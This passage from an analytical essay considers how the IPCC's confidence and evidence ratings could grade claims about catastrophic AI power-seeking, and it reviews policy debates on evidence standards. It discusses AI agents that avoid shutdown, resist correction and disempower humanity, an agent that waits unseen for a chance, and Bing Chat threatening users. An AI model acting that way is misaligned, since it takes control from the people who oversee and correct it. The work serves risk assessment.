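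The comparison fails because AI researchers, unlike oceanographers, have not tested how well their theory describes the real world. The theorem and its application to the real world therefore need separate ratings, much as the IPCC treated Clausius–Clapeyron and relative humidity as separate questions.

If Goal Realization is nearly true by definition, it is not a finding, and rating it adds nothing. The rating may also mislead, because two of the six rows in the table have robust evidence, and a hurried reader could conclude that a third of the case for catastrophe is established. The guidance offers some support for leaving such claims out, because it tells authors not to make findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning".

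However, critics and defenders disagree about which claims are definitions. Whether the orthogonality thesis is a definition depends on the definition of "intelligence", so an assessor who omitted the thesis without explanation would be taking Bostrom's side. It would be better to put the definition of "intelligence" in the traceable account, without a rating, and say who rejects it.

**Only conditional findings deserve a rating.** Instead of rating "AI agents will seek power", a team could rate a finding such as "If an agent maximises a single open-ended goal, looks far ahead and can prevent its own shutdown without giving up much, it will usually do so." The theorems and game-playing programs support this well. Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival in general, but both might accept this finding with the condition about not giving up much. Its rating would be robust evidence and high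 agreement.

But an author can make any conditional safe to assert by adding to the "if" clause. "If an AI system wanted to rule the world and nobody could stop it, it would rule the world" deserves very high confidence and is useless to a government. The uncertainty moves to whether the condition is true, and readers tend to forget conditions. This approach is right only if the assessors also rate the "if" clause, just as prominently and alongside the conditional. With that addition it is the best of the four, because it places the disagreement where Carlsmith's reviewers actually disagreed.

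### Three repairs and their costs

Even a team that chose its findings well could not record the quality of an argument on the IPCC's scale. There are at least three ways to fix this without abandoning the system.

**A separate rating for argument quality.** The simplest version would have three labels, and an assessor might apply them like this:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No known flaw | The conclusion follows, and nobody seriously disputes the premises | The power-seeking theorems, as mathematics |
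| Open | The conclusion follows, but people dispute one or more premises | Carlsmith's six premises |
| Gap | A step is missing or a word changes its meaning | Moving directly from "power is useful" to "AI will disempower us" |

These labels would let readers see that Garfinkel and Soares agree about the quality of Carlsmith's report despite disagreeing about its conclusion. They would also reward authors for writing out their premises.

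A fine scale would be falsely precise, because it would show differences that another group of raters would not find. Raters of short debating arguments have agreed only modestly, and the experts in Cooper and colleagues' study found scores in the middle of the range the hardest to settle. Coarse labels avoid false precision, but almost every serious argument about AI would then be "open", which would be of little use to a minister. People may also read "no known flaw" as "true". Kause and colleagues found that confidence ratings already shift experts' sense of how probable something is, and a third rating would give readers one more thing to confuse with probability.

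Under paragraph 11C of the guidance, when authors can estimate something only to an order of magnitude and the result is particularly sensitive to specific assumptions, they should also evaluate their confidence in those assumptions. A chapter could extend this rule to any finding that comes from a theory by listing its linking assumptions and rating each one. For the claim that agents will seek power, these would include that training gives systems a stable goal, that the goal is open-ended, and that nothing else the system values outweighs it.

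Listing an argument's assumptions and rating each one would take little work and would do more than the other repairs to show researchers what to study. But nobody knows when the list is complete. An author can make any conclusion look fragile by listing more assumptions, as Soares and Kokotajlo complained about Carlsmith's format, or make it look solid by leaving some out. The ratings also combine badly. If a conclusion needs five independent assumptions and the team rates each one "likely", meaning 66% to 100%, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from about 13% to 100%. That range is compatible with almost any view, so the ratings should not be multiplied into a single figure.

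Assessors could present the arguments as unrated scenarios beside their rated findings. The IPCC did something similar for ice cliffs, although it attached low confidence to the numbers. AI assessors already use scenarios, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce four from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that range from stagnation to accelerating progress by 2030. A scenario of catastrophic power-seeking could describe how the steps fit together without suggesting that the assessors know how likely it is.

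However, a scenario without a rating may influence readers more than a finding with one, because people remember stories and supply their own probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers adjust even calibrated words to the size of the consequences, and the consequences in these scenarios are among the largest possible. There is also no obvious rule for keeping scenarios out. If assessors include a scenario in which a machine takes over the world, somebody will ask them to include one in which a machine cures every disease, and the two will look equally well supported. Assessors would need an entry test, which could require a complete chain of steps, a list of what would have to be true, and the main reasons the outcome might not happen.

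The repairs work better together than alone. A chapter that combined them might contain a passage like this:

> An agent that plans far ahead in pursuit of a single open-ended goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off (robust evidence, high agreement; no known flaw in the reasoning). Researchers do not know whether current training methods produce such agents (limited evidence, low agreement). If these methods do, and people cannot correct the agents, humanity might permanently lose control. The panel cannot rule out this scenario and does not know its probability.

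The passage contains no percentage or confidence level, but it would show a reader which question to ask a developer. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has time to try something similar. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

### What depends on the grade

Governments will use a grade to decide whether to act now or wait. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may introduce measures that don't work and are hard to remove, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The UN panel describes the same problem and adds that evidence lags behind AI development, so it may arrive too late to use. For most risks, the delay means that some people suffer harm before a government responds,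 but for the risk in the last row of the table, the evidence would be conclusive only once the catastrophe had happened.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had objected to the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of the mass-casualty harms it was meant to prevent. If legislators hold to this standard, they will not regulate a risk rated "limited evidence".

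Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors defended a more moderate version in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), arguing that if governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks behind it should meet a high standard of evidence. A larger group of twenty published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* the following year. This kind of rule fits the IPCC's grid quite well, because the required rating can be higher for more committal policies. A government might demand robust evidence before it banned a type of AI system, but accept limited evidence as a reason to pay for research.

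Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), said that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, is "not meaningful" because there is no past data with which to calibrate the predictions. They also argued against the precautionary principle and wanted policymakers to avoid acting on speculative estimates.

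Their first point is very close to the IPCC's rule on probabilities, and the huge spread of estimates for Carlsmith's argument suggests that they were right. But the lack of a defensible number does not mean that the danger is small or that governments should do nothing about it. The IPCC also had no good probability for collapsing ice cliffs, and it still showed governments what might happen.

The most direct reply to these calls for evidence is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that setting the standard too high can prevent people from collecting it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation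 and requiring nutrition facts on packaging is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

They also argue that the evidence is biased in ways that no rating would reveal. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Effects that are easy to measure get more study, and a record without accidents can mislead, as *Challenger*'s nine successful missions did. Each of these problems would lower the evidence rating for Goal Pursuit, whether or not the claim is true. In a field like this, a rating of "limited evidence" partly reflects how much companies choose to publish.

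Casper and colleagues compare present calls for evidence with those of the tobacco industry in the 1960s. They also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote Bommasani's 2024 article had company affiliations that it did not list. A note about several authors' unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument. The tobacco comparison is incomplete because researchers had compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers in large studies by 1965. The industry was therefore denying evidence that existed, whereas the evidence on catastrophic power-seeking is missing.

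The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani's group objects to burdensome commitments without strong evidence, but most of the commitments Casper's group wants would impose little burden. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

A calculation with invented costs shows why the price of a measure matters so much. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The sceptical forecasters in the eight-week project had a median estimate of 0.12%, so to them the measure would be worth 1,000 × 0.0012 × 0.1, or 0.12 units. The concerned group's median was 20%, so to them it would be worth 20 units:

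| Cost of the measure | Worth it at 0.12%? | Worth it at 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 units | Yes | Yes |
| 5 units | No | Yes |
| 50 units | No | No |

The disagreement affects only the middle row. Both groups should want the cheap measure, and neither should want the most expensive one. A critic could reply that the result depends on the 1,000, and that a large enough loss would justify any measure at any probability. This is a good reason not to base decisions about expensive policies on such a calculation, but cheap measures that also produce evidence depend on it much less.

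The wording also affects which kind of mistake is more likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that authors can frame findings to minimise either false alarms or missed dangers. "There is no direct evidence that AI agents would disempower humanity" guards against a false alarm, and "current evidence cannot exclude it" guards against a missed danger. Both sentences are true, but a missed catastrophe would be irreversible and a false alarm usually would not, so an assessor has some reason to print both and none to print only the first.

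Casper and colleagues list 15 evidence-seeking goals for regulators. Several would bear on Goal Pursuit, including incident reporting, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and a duty for developers to document how they can shut their systems down. They expect the burden to be light, partly because leading developers have already promised some of these steps. In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions: Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the EU had a rule in force on shutdown procedures, which they counted as partial, and Brazil had proposed one. Shutdown documents could show whether people can still switch a system off, and incident reports could show how often systems resist. This evidence could move the rating for Goal Pursuit up or down within a few years, but not the rating for Catastrophic Goal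 Pursuit, because an agent waiting for a better opportunity would leave no incident to report.
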